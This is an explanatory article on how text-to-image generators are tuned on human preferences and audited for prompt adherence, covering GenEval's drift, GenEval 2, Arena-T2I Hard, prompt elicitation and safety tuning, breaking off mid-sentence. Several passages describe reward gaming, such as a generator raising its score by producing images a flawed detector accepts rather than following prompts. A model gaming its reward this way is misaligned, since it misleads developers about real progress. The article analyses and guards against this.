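Both judges rated the combination of checklist and preference scores much higher than either score alone. Training on the checklist alone washed out detail and removed some of the requested style and scenery. The constraint questions clearly helped according to Gemini but made almost no difference according to GPT-5.4, though they helped according to both judges when PickScore replaced the Arena scorer. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose each run's best version using the same prompts and Gemini's verdicts, so the Gemini figures are probably somewhat high.

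Even the best of these versions had faults that its training score didn't penalise. The researchers examined 205 of its failures and found garbled lettering that nobody had requested, and photorealistic pictures where the prompt specified an illustration style. They added a detector for each fault and used it as a veto on the preference score:

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image gets no credit for being attractive, but passing the check adds nothing to the score, so the generator can't raise its score just by passing. Adding the detectors' results to the reward as an ordinary score worked much worse. Gemini chose that version 52.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the version with vetoes.

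The vetoes didn't improve the overall result by themselves, but the models trained with and without them failed on different prompts. Averaging the two models' weight changes raised Gemini's figure to 66.0 per cent. In blind votes on Arena, the averaged model scored 1,202 points and the original 1,133. The gap implies that people would choose the averaged model's image about 60 per cent of the time.

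The method still depends on someone noticing each new fault. When Ban and colleagues applied it to another generator, Ideogram 4, they found that tuning could badly damage its lettering, so they added a separate score that compares the text in the image with the text the prompt requested.

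## Audits of finished systems: what they get right and wrong

Audits compare finished systems, including commercial ones whose developers keep their training secret, whereas training experiments compare one generator before and after tuning. An auditor gives every system the same prompts and checks what each picture shows. Software usually does the checking in an audit, so its results can contain the same errors as an automatic training score.

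### How GenEval scores an image

Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt published GenEval in 2023, and many papers on new generators report it. Its short prompts, such as "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear", test the six skills listed earlier, with counts no higher than four. The scoring works as follows:

1. An object detector outlines and names the objects in the image. It learned to do this from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.
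2. For a count, a program compares the number of outlines with the number requested.
3. For a colour, the program masks the background around the object, and CLIP matches what remains to one of ten colours.
4. For a position, the program draws a box around each object and compares the boxes' coordinates.

An image passes only if it meets every requirement. Kamath and colleagues point out weaknesses in these rules. A suitcase correctly drawn under a table would probably fail, because their bounding boxes overlap too much. Background showing through an object with holes can also spoil the colour check. Even so, GenEval agreed with human judges on 83 per cent of images when it came out, and on 91 per cent of those where the judges were unanimous.

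### Why GenEval stopped working

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a new comparison with human judges, covering eight generators. Three people judged each image, which gave 23,226 judgements. For seven of the generators, the table shows the share of images that passed. The last column uses prompts that a language model had expanded.

| System | GenEval | People | People, rewritten prompts |
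|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest systems, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That is a large error for a test on which developers often claim gains of two or three points. The error also put Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked it first.

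Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, and the output of newer generators looks less and less like them. In one case, Bagel drew a toothbrush in the position the prompt specified, and the detector labelled it a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky, so the surroundings probably caused the error.

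With rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8 per cent of the images from each of the four newest systems correct, so GenEval could barely separate these systems even with perfect scoring. Developers still report GenEval scores. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which presents a new generator, lists 0.87 for FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image and 0.84 for GPT-Image-1, a difference well within the detector's error.

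Drift can also make training gains look larger than they are. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63 to 95 per cent. If the detector underrates that model as much as it underrates the larger version in the table, people would have accepted about 70 per cent of its images before training. About seven of the 32 points gained would then come from producing images that the detector accepts, not from following prompts better.

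### GenEval 2: many parts right, few whole prompts

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, a harder replacement with 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements. Elements are counted like the nine parts of the cube prompt, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Object counts go up to seven, and half of the 40 objects are not in COCO. Templates combine the words mostly at random, giving prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", so knowing what usually appears together is of little help to a generator.

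For half of the prompts, people marked which elements the image showed. Qwen-Image did best when it received rewritten prompts. It got 85.3 per cent of elements right, but only 35.8 per cent of its images had every element right.

Most of this difference comes from small error rates compounding, as in the earlier cube example. If errors were independent, an image for a prompt with n elements would be fully correct with probability 0.853ⁿ. That is 62 per cent for three elements, 20 per cent for ten, and 38 per cent on average over all eight prompt lengths.

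However, results on long prompts are worse than this calculation predicts. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's results with the original prompts, where it got 84.4 per cent of elements right.

| Elements in the prompt | Fully correct if errors were independent | Fully correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% |
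| 8 | 26% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |

Each figure from human raters is based on about 50 images, so any one could be several points off, but the figures for the four longest prompt lengths all fall below the prediction. This is partly because long prompts contain harder elements. The templates allow up to 11 elements: three objects, each with one attribute and one count, and two relations between them. A prompt with ten elements must therefore include at least two counts and one relation, while a prompt with three may include neither.

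Counts and relations are where these systems fail most often:

| Element | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Attribute | 68% | 86% | 91% |
| Count | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Position | 37% | 60% | 70% |
| Verb, such as "chasing" | 44% | 71% | 87% |

Qwen-Image and Gemini almost never left out a requested object, but they got three in ten counts wrong. Many of the attribute errors came from putting a requested attribute on the wrong object.

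### Scoring GenEval 2 automatically

Asking people to check every new system would be slow and expensive, so Kamath and colleagues also designed an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. The templates that produce the prompts also produce one question for each element. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the image and gives the correct answer to question i a probability pᵢ. For a prompt with N elements, the two versions of the score are

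element score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

prompt score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose an image for the nine-element cube prompt shows only two cubes. The model gives a probability of 0.05 to the count and 0.98 to each of the other eight elements. The element score is 0.88, and the prompt score is lower, at 0.70, because multiplication gives a single failure more weight.

But the chance that the whole image is right is the product of the probabilities, about 0.04, and taking the ninth root raises it to 0.70. This is why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has a prompt score of 44.6 even though people found only 31.0 per cent of its images fully correct. The prompt score is useful for ranking systems, but it overstates how often their images are fully correct.

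Soft-TIFA ranks images well. Given one image that people judged fully correct and one that they did not, it scores the correct one higher 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for VQAScore using the same model. Soft-TIFA also seems to drift more slowly. When Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with older vision-language models, it became less accurate on images from generators released after those models, and Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy.

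Verbs are an exception. People accepted 65 per cent of the verb relations drawn by the four newest systems, but Soft-TIFA gave those relations an average score of only 31. Automatic results on GenEval 2 therefore exaggerate how badly generators handle verbs.

In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image-2.1 to make the corrections that a vision-language model had suggested for its images. Its Soft-TIFA prompt score rose from 13.3 to 40.4, and to 50.3 when the system could also revise each image once. Even the highest score leaves plenty of room for improvement. Some of the gain may come from repairing a poor set-up, because the starting score is suspiciously low. The original Qwen-Image scored 33.8 in Kamath and colleagues' test.

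### What rewriting the prompt adds

For GenEval 2, GPT-4o expanded each prompt to at most 110 words, and annotators compared the resulting image with the original prompt. Expanding the prompts raised the share of fully correct images from 15.3 to 29.5 per cent for FLUX.1-dev and from 26.8 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen-Image. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the share rose only from 31.0 to 32.3 per cent, possibly because Gemini already interprets short prompts well.

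With fuller prompts, FLUX.1-dev's share of correct elements rose from 67.0 to 80.4 per cent with no change to its weights. The model could therefore draw many of the scenes it had failed on, but needed a more detailed description. Developers can get a large gain in adherence by expanding prompts before they collect any preference pairs.

The gain from rewriting prompts depends on the rewriter. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of prompts at the limits of current systems, tried two rewriters with GPT-Image-2.5. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score under the test's strict rule from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference. Even GPT-5.6 Sol brought very little improvement in spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, where the generator must still place each object correctly even if the prompt spells out its position.

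Rewriting a prompt can also add things that nobody requested. *WeGenBench* tested ERNIE-Image-Turbo with and without its prompt enhancer on prompts that ask for lettering. The images contained 86 per cent of the requested characters either way, but the share of characters in the images that belonged to the requested text fell from 71 per cent without the enhancer to 61 per cent with it, probably because the enhancer adds signs and labels to the scene. The same problem may explain why GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which both enhance prompts automatically, have low lettering scores despite following prompts well in other respects.

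### Long prompts from real users

Templated prompts are easy to check, but they describe scenes few people ask for, such as a green bagel beside a metal flamingo. *Arena-T2I Hard*, published in June 2026, uses 310 prompts that people typed into Arena between January and March 2026. The researchers picked long prompts with many separate requirements. The prompts average about 430 words and 30 yes/no checks, which use the dependency gating described earlier.

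The table shows the share of checks that each of 11 commercial systems passed, according to Gemini 3 Flash, and the system's rank in Arena's public votes.

| System | Checks passed | Rank in public votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 14 |
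| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 |

On two older tests, DPG-Bench and DSG, nearly all of these systems score above 0.9. Here they are 33 points apart, and even the best one misses many details. One prompt asked for a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a lip ring and a tattoo with specific wording. Gemini 3 Pro Image got all three wrong and failed about 17 of the prompt's 74 checks.

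The order of the top two is uncertain. Gemini models wrote the questions and judged the answers, which could favour a Gemini generator. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, Grok Imagine scored 0.803 and Gemini 3 Pro Image 0.802, although Gemini 3 Flash was still the judge.

The best score of 0.855 on Arena-T2I Hard isn't comparable with the 35.8 per cent on GenEval 2. On Arena-T2I Hard, an image earns credit for each check it passes, while the GenEval 2 figure is the share of images with nothing wrong. If a system passed each of 30 checks independently with probability 0.855, fewer than 1 per cent of its images would pass them all. The true share is probably higher, because gated failures come in clusters, but it would still be small. GenEval 2's element-level figure of 85.3 per cent is closer in kind to 0.855, but the two still aren't comparable, because GenEval 2's prompts are much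 simpler and people judged the images.

### Do popular systems follow prompts best?

*Arena-T2I Hard* concludes that rank in Arena's public votes is a weak guide to prompt adherence, and that voters sometimes favour appearance over adherence. Recraft V4 is 29th in the votes but fourth of the 11 systems in adherence, while HunyuanImage 3.0 is 15th in the votes but tenth in adherence.

The two rankings still have much in common. The same three systems lead both, Ideogram 3 is last in both, and the rank correlation across the 11 systems is about 0.64. The gaps in the extreme cases also look larger in ranks than in votes. HunyuanImage 3.0 has 1,151 Arena points and Recraft V4 has 1,109, so people would choose HunyuanImage over Recraft about 56 per cent of the time.

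The mismatch could also come from the prompts rather than from taste. Arena's ranking covers all kinds of prompts, while the adherence scores come from 310 unusually demanding ones. Recraft scores 0.956 and HunyuanImage 0.947 on DPG-Bench, so voters with simpler requests may see little difference in adherence and choose on looks because the images differ in little else. Researchers would need votes and adherence checks on the same images to test this.

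### Systems released since

Four tests from 2026 cover newer systems. *WeGenBench* checks 2,000 general prompts in Chinese and English with nearly 18,000 yes/no questions. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with professional artists to write 1,000 prompts, and trained a judge on more than 130,000 images rated by people with art degrees. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compares four systems on 48 detailed descriptions. *GenOlympiad* includes GPT-Image-2.5, from the model family OpenAI released with ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) says the release made OpenAI's image models better at following instructions over several turns of a conversation, which single-prompt tests don't measure.

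| Test | Leading system | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WeGenBench* | GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 | 97% | Checks passed |
| *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 out of 100 | Points for criteria met, minus penalties for errors |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-Image-2 | 65.9 out of 100 | Rubric points for alignment with the prompt, where a plain pass earns 60 |
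| *GenOlympiad* | Nano Banana Pro (another name for Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 23.9 out of 100 | Performance under the strict rule |

The scores range from 97 to 24 mainly because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count. On ordinary requests, the best systems now get nearly every detail right. WeGenBench has about nine questions per prompt, so if errors were independent, a system that passed 97 per cent of checks would get about three images in four completely right. On prompts chosen to be hard, the same generation of systems usually fails. GPT-Image-2.5 scores 14.9 on GenOlympiad under the strict rule, though that is well above GPT-Image-1's 5.2.

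Li and colleagues give GPT-Image-2 a score of 65.9. Their judge awards 0 points for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work, so a system that did everything correctly, with no excellent results, would score 60. The 65.9 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-Image-2 gets a third of each prompt wrong. It also doesn't show how many failures the excellent results offset.

### What still goes wrong

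Some systems still miscount objects. A kitchen scene in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* had to contain exactly four chairs and two stools. FLUX.2 scored 93.2 on it, while HunyuanImage 3.0 miscounted most of the objects and scored 3.6.

*WeGenBench* lists counting and negation as the weakest skills across all the systems it tested. Negation means leaving out what the prompt rules out, and even the best systems do it unreliably. They also struggle when several subjects each need their own details. One prompt assigned a particular instrument to each of five mariachi musicians, and both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 left out instruments or gave them to the wrong player.

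Generators can also fail when a prompt describes an unusual version of a common object. When prompted for a white tennis ball, GPT-Image-2 drew the usual yellow-green one. It can draw a white ball, but its training images contain so many yellow-green tennis balls that the word "white" had too little effect.

The systems often render large, short lettering correctly, but not small, dense text. On English user interfaces, no system in WeGenBench scored above 0.55 on a measure that combines missing and extra characters. Across all the lettering prompts, the best system, Seedream 4.5, reproduced only 59 per cent of the requested pieces of text exactly. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the software that reads the text sometimes splits a correct phrase in two and marks it wrong.

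Li and colleagues found that all 18 systems they tested did badly on anatomy, physical logic, animals, the structure of objects, and contact between things, such as a hand gripping a cup. The best score for anatomy was 20.9. Since any pass earns at least 60 points, the judge found a clear defect in at least 65 per cent of the images it checked for anatomy. Most of these faults are not strictly failures to follow the prompt. A prompt for a violinist doesn't state that she has five fingers on each hand, and Li and colleagues count only contact as part of alignment with the prompt. But a user will still be unhappy with a six-fingered hand, even if her prompt didn't mention fingers.

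### How much of this is due to preference tuning?

These audits rank whole systems, which differ in much more than their tuning, so neither GPT-Image-2's lead nor the improvement from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5 is evidence for or against preference modelling.

*Arena-T2I Hard* gives a rough sense of how much tuning contributes, because it also tested its own tuned generators on the same 310 prompts with the same judge. Its best version of FLUX.1-dev scored 0.529, about level with Ideogram 3, the weakest commercial system. Tuning had closed a fifth of the gap between FLUX.1-dev and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The rest could come from a bigger model and better data, or from more and better preference tuning at Google. Auditors could separate these explanations only if a developer let them test the same system with and without its preference tuning.

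## Deployed systems and what users leave unsaid

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have described how they tune their commercial image generators on human preferences, which gives some idea of what tuning adds in a large production system. An image that follows the prompt perfectly can still disappoint users, because they rarely type everything they want.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually pretrain a generator on a huge collection of captioned pictures, fine-tune it on a smaller, carefully chosen set, and then use human preferences. The table shows the later stages for four systems, as described in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), *Seedream 4.0* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

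| System | Stages after pretraining | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | Fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, group-relative policy optimisation | The best and worst of several images |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | Fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, three further rounds of reward-based tuning | Not described |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | Continued training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback | Not described |
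| Qwen-Image-2.0 (Alibaba) | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation into one model | Mostly single images, scored from 1 to 5 |

For Qwen-Image, annotators saw several images for one prompt and picked the best and the worst. They could also mark them all unsatisfactory, which an ordinary preference pair can't record. Some prompts came with a reference picture, and if the generated images differed greatly from it, annotators marked the worst one as the loser. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes this procedure but doesn't give the number of choices or the criteria for the best image.

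Prompt adherence is only one aim of these stages, and often not the main one. Tencent used direct preference optimisation to reduce distortions and artefacts, and the last two rounds to make images clearer and more realistic. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* lists adherence among the aims of the round in between, but its fuller description of that round covers aesthetics, defects and image editing instead, including how well edits preserve faces and the parts of a picture that should stay the same. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a narrower final stage. After direct preference optimisation on general prompts, the model's developers ran reinforcement learning on a small set of prompts for posters, product labels and other lettering.

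For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues replaced choices between images with ratings of single images. A vision-language model learns to predict the rating, and the score is the average rating it expects:

r(x, c) = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

Unlike a choice between two images for a prompt, ratings can show that both are poor. When the researchers tuned the generator with each kind of scorer, the scorer trained on ratings led to finer texture and fewer artefacts, at least in their example pictures. They attribute this to the ratings, but the annotators' instructions also differed. Those who rated single images judged quality and realism, while those who compared pairs had to prioritise how well the images matched the prompt.

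The finished system uses separate scorers for adherence, aesthetics and portraits. The adherence scorer gives a low score to any image with missing objects or wrong counts, even if the colours are correct.

OpenAI discloses much less. Its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has one paragraph on training data, which mentions public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The card doesn't say whether that information includes choices between images, list the training stages, or compare the model before and after preference tuning. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* counts OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana among the leading systems, most of which are closed, so outsiders can't make that comparison themselves.

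### Results before and after tuning

Xu and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They tested Qwen-Image-2.0 on Qwen-Image-Bench, which uses prompts written by artists and where a plain pass earns 60 points.

| Quality | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Image quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
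| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

Adherence improved, but by less than the overall score. In public arena votes, the tuned model scored 1,193 points and the earlier version 1,115, which implies that people would choose the tuned model's image over the earlier version's about 61 per cent of the time. The votes don't show how much of that preference was due to how well the images followed the prompt.

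The original Qwen-Image improved from 0.87 to 0.91 on GenEval after both preference stages, according to *Qwen-Image Technical Report*. The position score improved most, from 0.76 to 0.87, as it did in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Some of the gain may again come from images that are easier for GenEval's detector to recognise.

These gains are much smaller than Flow-GRPO's 32 points on GenEval, partly because the generators were better to begin with. ByteDance reports no comparable figures. *Seedream 4.0* states that every stage brought a significant improvement, but the specific benefits it names are in image editing and come from the first two stages.

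### Why a perfect match can still disappoint

A short prompt fits many pictures. The teacher's prompt for three red cubes and a blue ball doesn't specify the background, lighting, camera angle, spacing, cube size or drawing style. If each of these six has three plausible values, 3⁶, or 729, kinds of picture match the prompt, and only a few may suit her counting exercise.

A checklist reward can't rank these pictures, because they all pass. A preference model can rank them, but it will favour whatever most of its annotators liked. To do better, a system has to guess the missing details, ask about them, or let the user correct the result.

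### Filling in the details automatically

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Alibaba trained a language model, the Prompt Enhancer, to rewrite users' prompts. The developers removed details such as lighting, texture, layout and background from detailed descriptions of pictures, to leave short prompts like those a user might type. The model learned to produce the detailed descriptions from the short prompts. The developers then trained it by reinforcement learning with a frozen image generator, rewarding rewrites for visual consistency, aesthetics and compliance with rules about the text.

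This teaches the model to produce plausible details, but not necessarily those a given user has in mind. During training, each short prompt has one correct expansion, the description it came from, although hundreds of others would fit equally well. The aesthetic reward then favours attractive expansions. A rewriter trained this way could easily give the teacher a sunlit classroom full of toys.

An image system can look up some of the details a prompt leaves out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before generating an image. This helps with facts, such as what a particular building looks like, but a search can't reveal that the teacher wants a plain background.

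The same mode can make several images from one prompt, which lets the user choose, provided that the images differ in ways that matter to her. *Visual Generation in the New Era* warns that longer supervised fine-tuning pushes a generator's output towards the most common patterns in its training data. This can reduce variety, so the teacher might have to choose between four nearly identical classrooms.

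### Asking the user

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a system that asks questions with pictures as the answers. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" might see a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and click on the one that should be the main element. The method, called APE, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the features that the user has already specified and proposes others that might matter.
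2. It imagines many complete versions of what the user might want, all consistent with the answers so far. These give a probability for each possible answer to each question.
3. The system picks the question with the highest expected gain and generates a picture for each answer. All the pictures use the same random seed, so they differ mainly in the feature in question.
4. The user clicks on a picture or types another answer, and the system adds the choice to its list.
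5. When the user asks for an image, a language model turns the list into a detailed prompt.

The expected gain of a question is

gain = −α × sum of pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and α is the importance of the feature. The rest of the formula is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is already certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

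Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the teacher wanting a plain background or a classroom. The entropy is 1 bit, and an importance of 0.8 gives a gain of 0.8. The colour of the table has four equally likely answers and an entropy of 2 bits, but an importance of only 0.2, so its gain is 0.4. The number of cubes is already known, so its gain is 0. The system therefore asks about the background, which has the largest gain.

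The probabilities come from a language model's estimate of what people usually want, so the method works less well for unusual requests. If 97 per cent of the imagined users wanted a classroom, the gain from asking about the background would fall to 0.16. The system would ask about the table first and might never ask about the background, which the teacher wants plain.

Wen and colleagues first tested APE on 29 professional design tasks, in which a language model simulated a user with a detailed design in mind. They measured how closely the final image resembled images made from the full description.

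| Method | Similarity (DINOv2) | Similarity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt only | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions chosen by a language model without the formula | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.621 |

Asking helped much more than rewriting, which had no access to the hidden design. The formula added little, and the difference between the last two rows is well within the margin of error. The gains were smaller on a second set of 30 everyday images.

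The researchers then recruited 128 people online. Each person received one of eight tasks, such as designing a logo, a poster or a bedroom, and decided what the result should look like. Half wrote and revised their own prompts, and half used APE. Each person had up to 15 minutes. Afterwards they rated on seven-point scales how well the system had helped them get what they wanted.

The ratings on four aspects totalled 21.84 with APE and 18.23 with manual prompting, which Wen and colleagues report as a 19.8 per cent improvement. The 3.61-point difference is 15 per cent of the available range, which runs from 4 to 28. Ratings of workload, including mental effort and frustration, did not differ significantly between the groups.

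APE may help beginners most. Among people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave an average total of 19.73, compared with 17.56 for the rest. With APE, the two groups' averages were nearly equal, at 21.80 and 21.86. The sample was too small to show that the benefit depends on experience.

The study relied on people's opinions of their own results, because nobody else knew what they had imagined. The questions may also have changed what participants wanted. One participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word one that included pastel murals and pop art. Some of those details were probably new ideas, so the higher ratings may partly reflect people finding something they liked.

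Asking questions also takes time and computing power. APE users answered about 11 questions on average and found only 53 per cent of them useful. A question with five answers needs five extra images. Some participants wanted an easier way to skip questions or go back. The user study didn't include automatic rewriting, so it doesn't show whether users would find the questions worth answering if a good rewriter were available.

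### Revising over several turns

With revision, the system draws something immediately and the user says what to change. This suits people who can spot a problem more easily than they can describe what they want in advance. The teacher may not think about the background until she sees a toy-filled classroom behind the cubes.

Revision works only if each change leaves the rest of the picture alone. If every edit had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a given detail, that detail would survive five edits only 77 per cent of the time. If removing the toys also removes the third cube, the teacher has to correct the picture again.

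In its launch announcement for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says that the model follows editing instructions over several turns more reliably than its predecessor, and that earlier changes are more likely to persist. The company illustrates these claims with videos but gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI also says that it cut image generation time by up to half, which makes repeated attempts less tedious.

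The same release lets users draw a sketch for the system to follow or attach a comment to part of an image. Both can convey wishes that are awkward to put into words. A rough drawing of three well-separated squares, for example, shows the spacing the teacher wants.

### Fitting a preference model to one person

A system could also learn what a user tends to leave unsaid from her earlier choices. A simple personal preference model adds a correction to the shared score:

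r_u(x, c) = r(x, c) + w_u · f(x, c)

Here f(x, c) is a list of measured features, such as how plain the background is, and w_u holds user u's weight for each one. Developers can fit the weights to her choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. A penalty on large weights keeps her scores close to everyone else's until there is enough evidence that her taste differs.

Suppose the shared model scores a decorated picture 0.4 higher than a plain one, and so predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose the decorated picture. If the teacher's past choices add 1.5 to the plain picture's score, the plain picture leads by 1.1, and the model predicts that she will choose it 75 per cent of the time. A scorer can also take information about the user as an extra input, as PAMELA does with its user profiles.

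The correction should apply only to taste, not to prompt adherence. If a user has often chosen beautiful images that lack objects she asked for, a model fitted to all her choices could learn that she doesn't mind missing objects. A separate adherence score, shared by all users, would prevent this.

Personal data is also scarce. The version of Pick-a-Pic used to train PickScore averages about 133 examples per user, spread over many subjects, and a new user has none. Tastes depend on the task, too. The teacher who wants plain backgrounds for counting exercises may want balloons on a party invitation, and a model of her general taste could get the invitation wrong. APE avoids this problem by asking about the picture at hand, but the user has to answer new questions each time.

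A single model for everyone fully satisfies fewer people as prompts leave more details open. Suppose 60 per cent of people share the majority taste on each of the six features that the cube prompt leaves open, and that these tastes are independent. A picture that follows the majority on every feature would then suit only 5 per cent of people completely. Real tastes are probably correlated, which would raise the figure. Even so, outsiders in Pick-a-Pic matched the original user's choice only 68 per cent of the time.

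Qwen-Image-2.0, a commercial system, uses a shared standard to score portraits. Xu and colleagues trained its portrait scorer on ratings of facial attractiveness and of realistic skin and hair, and describe the ratings as capturing "the standards of human beauty". The score has more weight for portraits than for lettering, but the weight does not depend on who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for a portrait of a tired shopkeeper gets an image from a generator tuned towards the annotators' idea of a good-looking face.

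## How this differs from safety tuning

Preference tuning aims to give users what they want. Safety tuning, which includes training and filtering, stops a system from producing certain images even when users ask for them. Researchers call both "alignment", and both can use the same algorithm, but they conflict when a user asks for a harmful image.

### One request, two scores

Suppose a prompt asks for a graphic picture of a violent attack on a real person in a street. A checklist for this prompt might have one item each for the person, the attack, the injuries and the street. An image with all four scores 1, and an image of the same person just standing in the street scores 0.5. Reinforcement learning on this score would make the violent image more likely and the harmless one less likely, even though a safety rule forbids the violent one.

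Subtracting a penalty for harm only partly solves this, because in a sum one quality can make up for another, as good lighting can make up for a missing ball. A safety rule works more like a limit:

choose the image x with the highest r(x, c) among those with h(x, c) ≤ L

Here r is the preference score for prompt c, h measures harm, and L is the most harm the rule allows. If every image that follows the prompt exceeds L, the system must draw something else or refuse. For the cube prompt, any sensible image is within L, so the rule should change nothing.

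| | Preference tuning for adherence | Safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give users what they asked for | Prevent images that nobody should get |
| Data | People's choices between images, or questions drawn from the prompt | Rules about content, with safe and unsafe examples |
| Training target | Make preferred or matching images more likely | Make unsafe images less likely, even if they match the prompt |
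| Test | Share of requested details shown, or people's comparisons | Share of harmful prompts that produce unsafe images, and of harmless prompts refused |
| Typical error | A missing ball or a wrong count | A harmful image that gets through, or a harmless request refused |

Safety rules differ between providers and cultures. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) even adapts safety tuning to individual users.

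### Filters, steering and erasure

Filters leave the generator unchanged. An input filter checks the prompt, and an output filter checks the finished image. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter for Stable Diffusion that compares an image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of unsafe concepts. Most of those concepts are sexual, so the filter often misses other kinds of harm. Filters also protect only the systems that run them, so researchers working on openly released models often try to make the generator itself safer.

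Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, steers each generation step away from unsafe content. It adds a third prediction, s, for a text that describes unsafe content, to the two that classifier-free guidance already makes (c with the prompt and u without it). In simplified form, each step uses

u + γ(c − u) − μ(s − u)

The γ term moves the picture towards the prompt, and the μ term moves it away from the unsafe content. For the violent prompt, c and s point in similar directions, so the two terms partly cancel and the attack becomes less visible. For the cube prompt, c and s should overlap little, but any overlap also weakens the prompt's effect.

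Erased Stable Diffusion, published by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues in 2023, builds a similar correction into the generator's weights. A frozen copy of the generator makes one prediction with the name of the unwanted concept, c, and one without it, u. The tuned network then learns to respond to that name with

u − η(c − u)

where η is a positive constant. This is guidance with the sign reversed, so naming the concept pushes the picture away from it. Once training ends, generation takes no extra computation.

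### The same algorithm with a different rule

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method first released as SafetyDPO, apply direct preference optimisation to safety. They create each training pair automatically:

1. A language model writes an unsafe prompt about one of 723 harmful concepts.
2. It rewrites the prompt without the harmful part, changing as little else as possible.
3. The image generator makes a picture for each prompt.
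4. The safe picture becomes the winner and the unsafe one the loser.

Nobody has to choose between the pictures, because the safety rule decides the winner in advance. If D(w over l, c) is the usual loss for preferring image w to image l for prompt c, the full loss is

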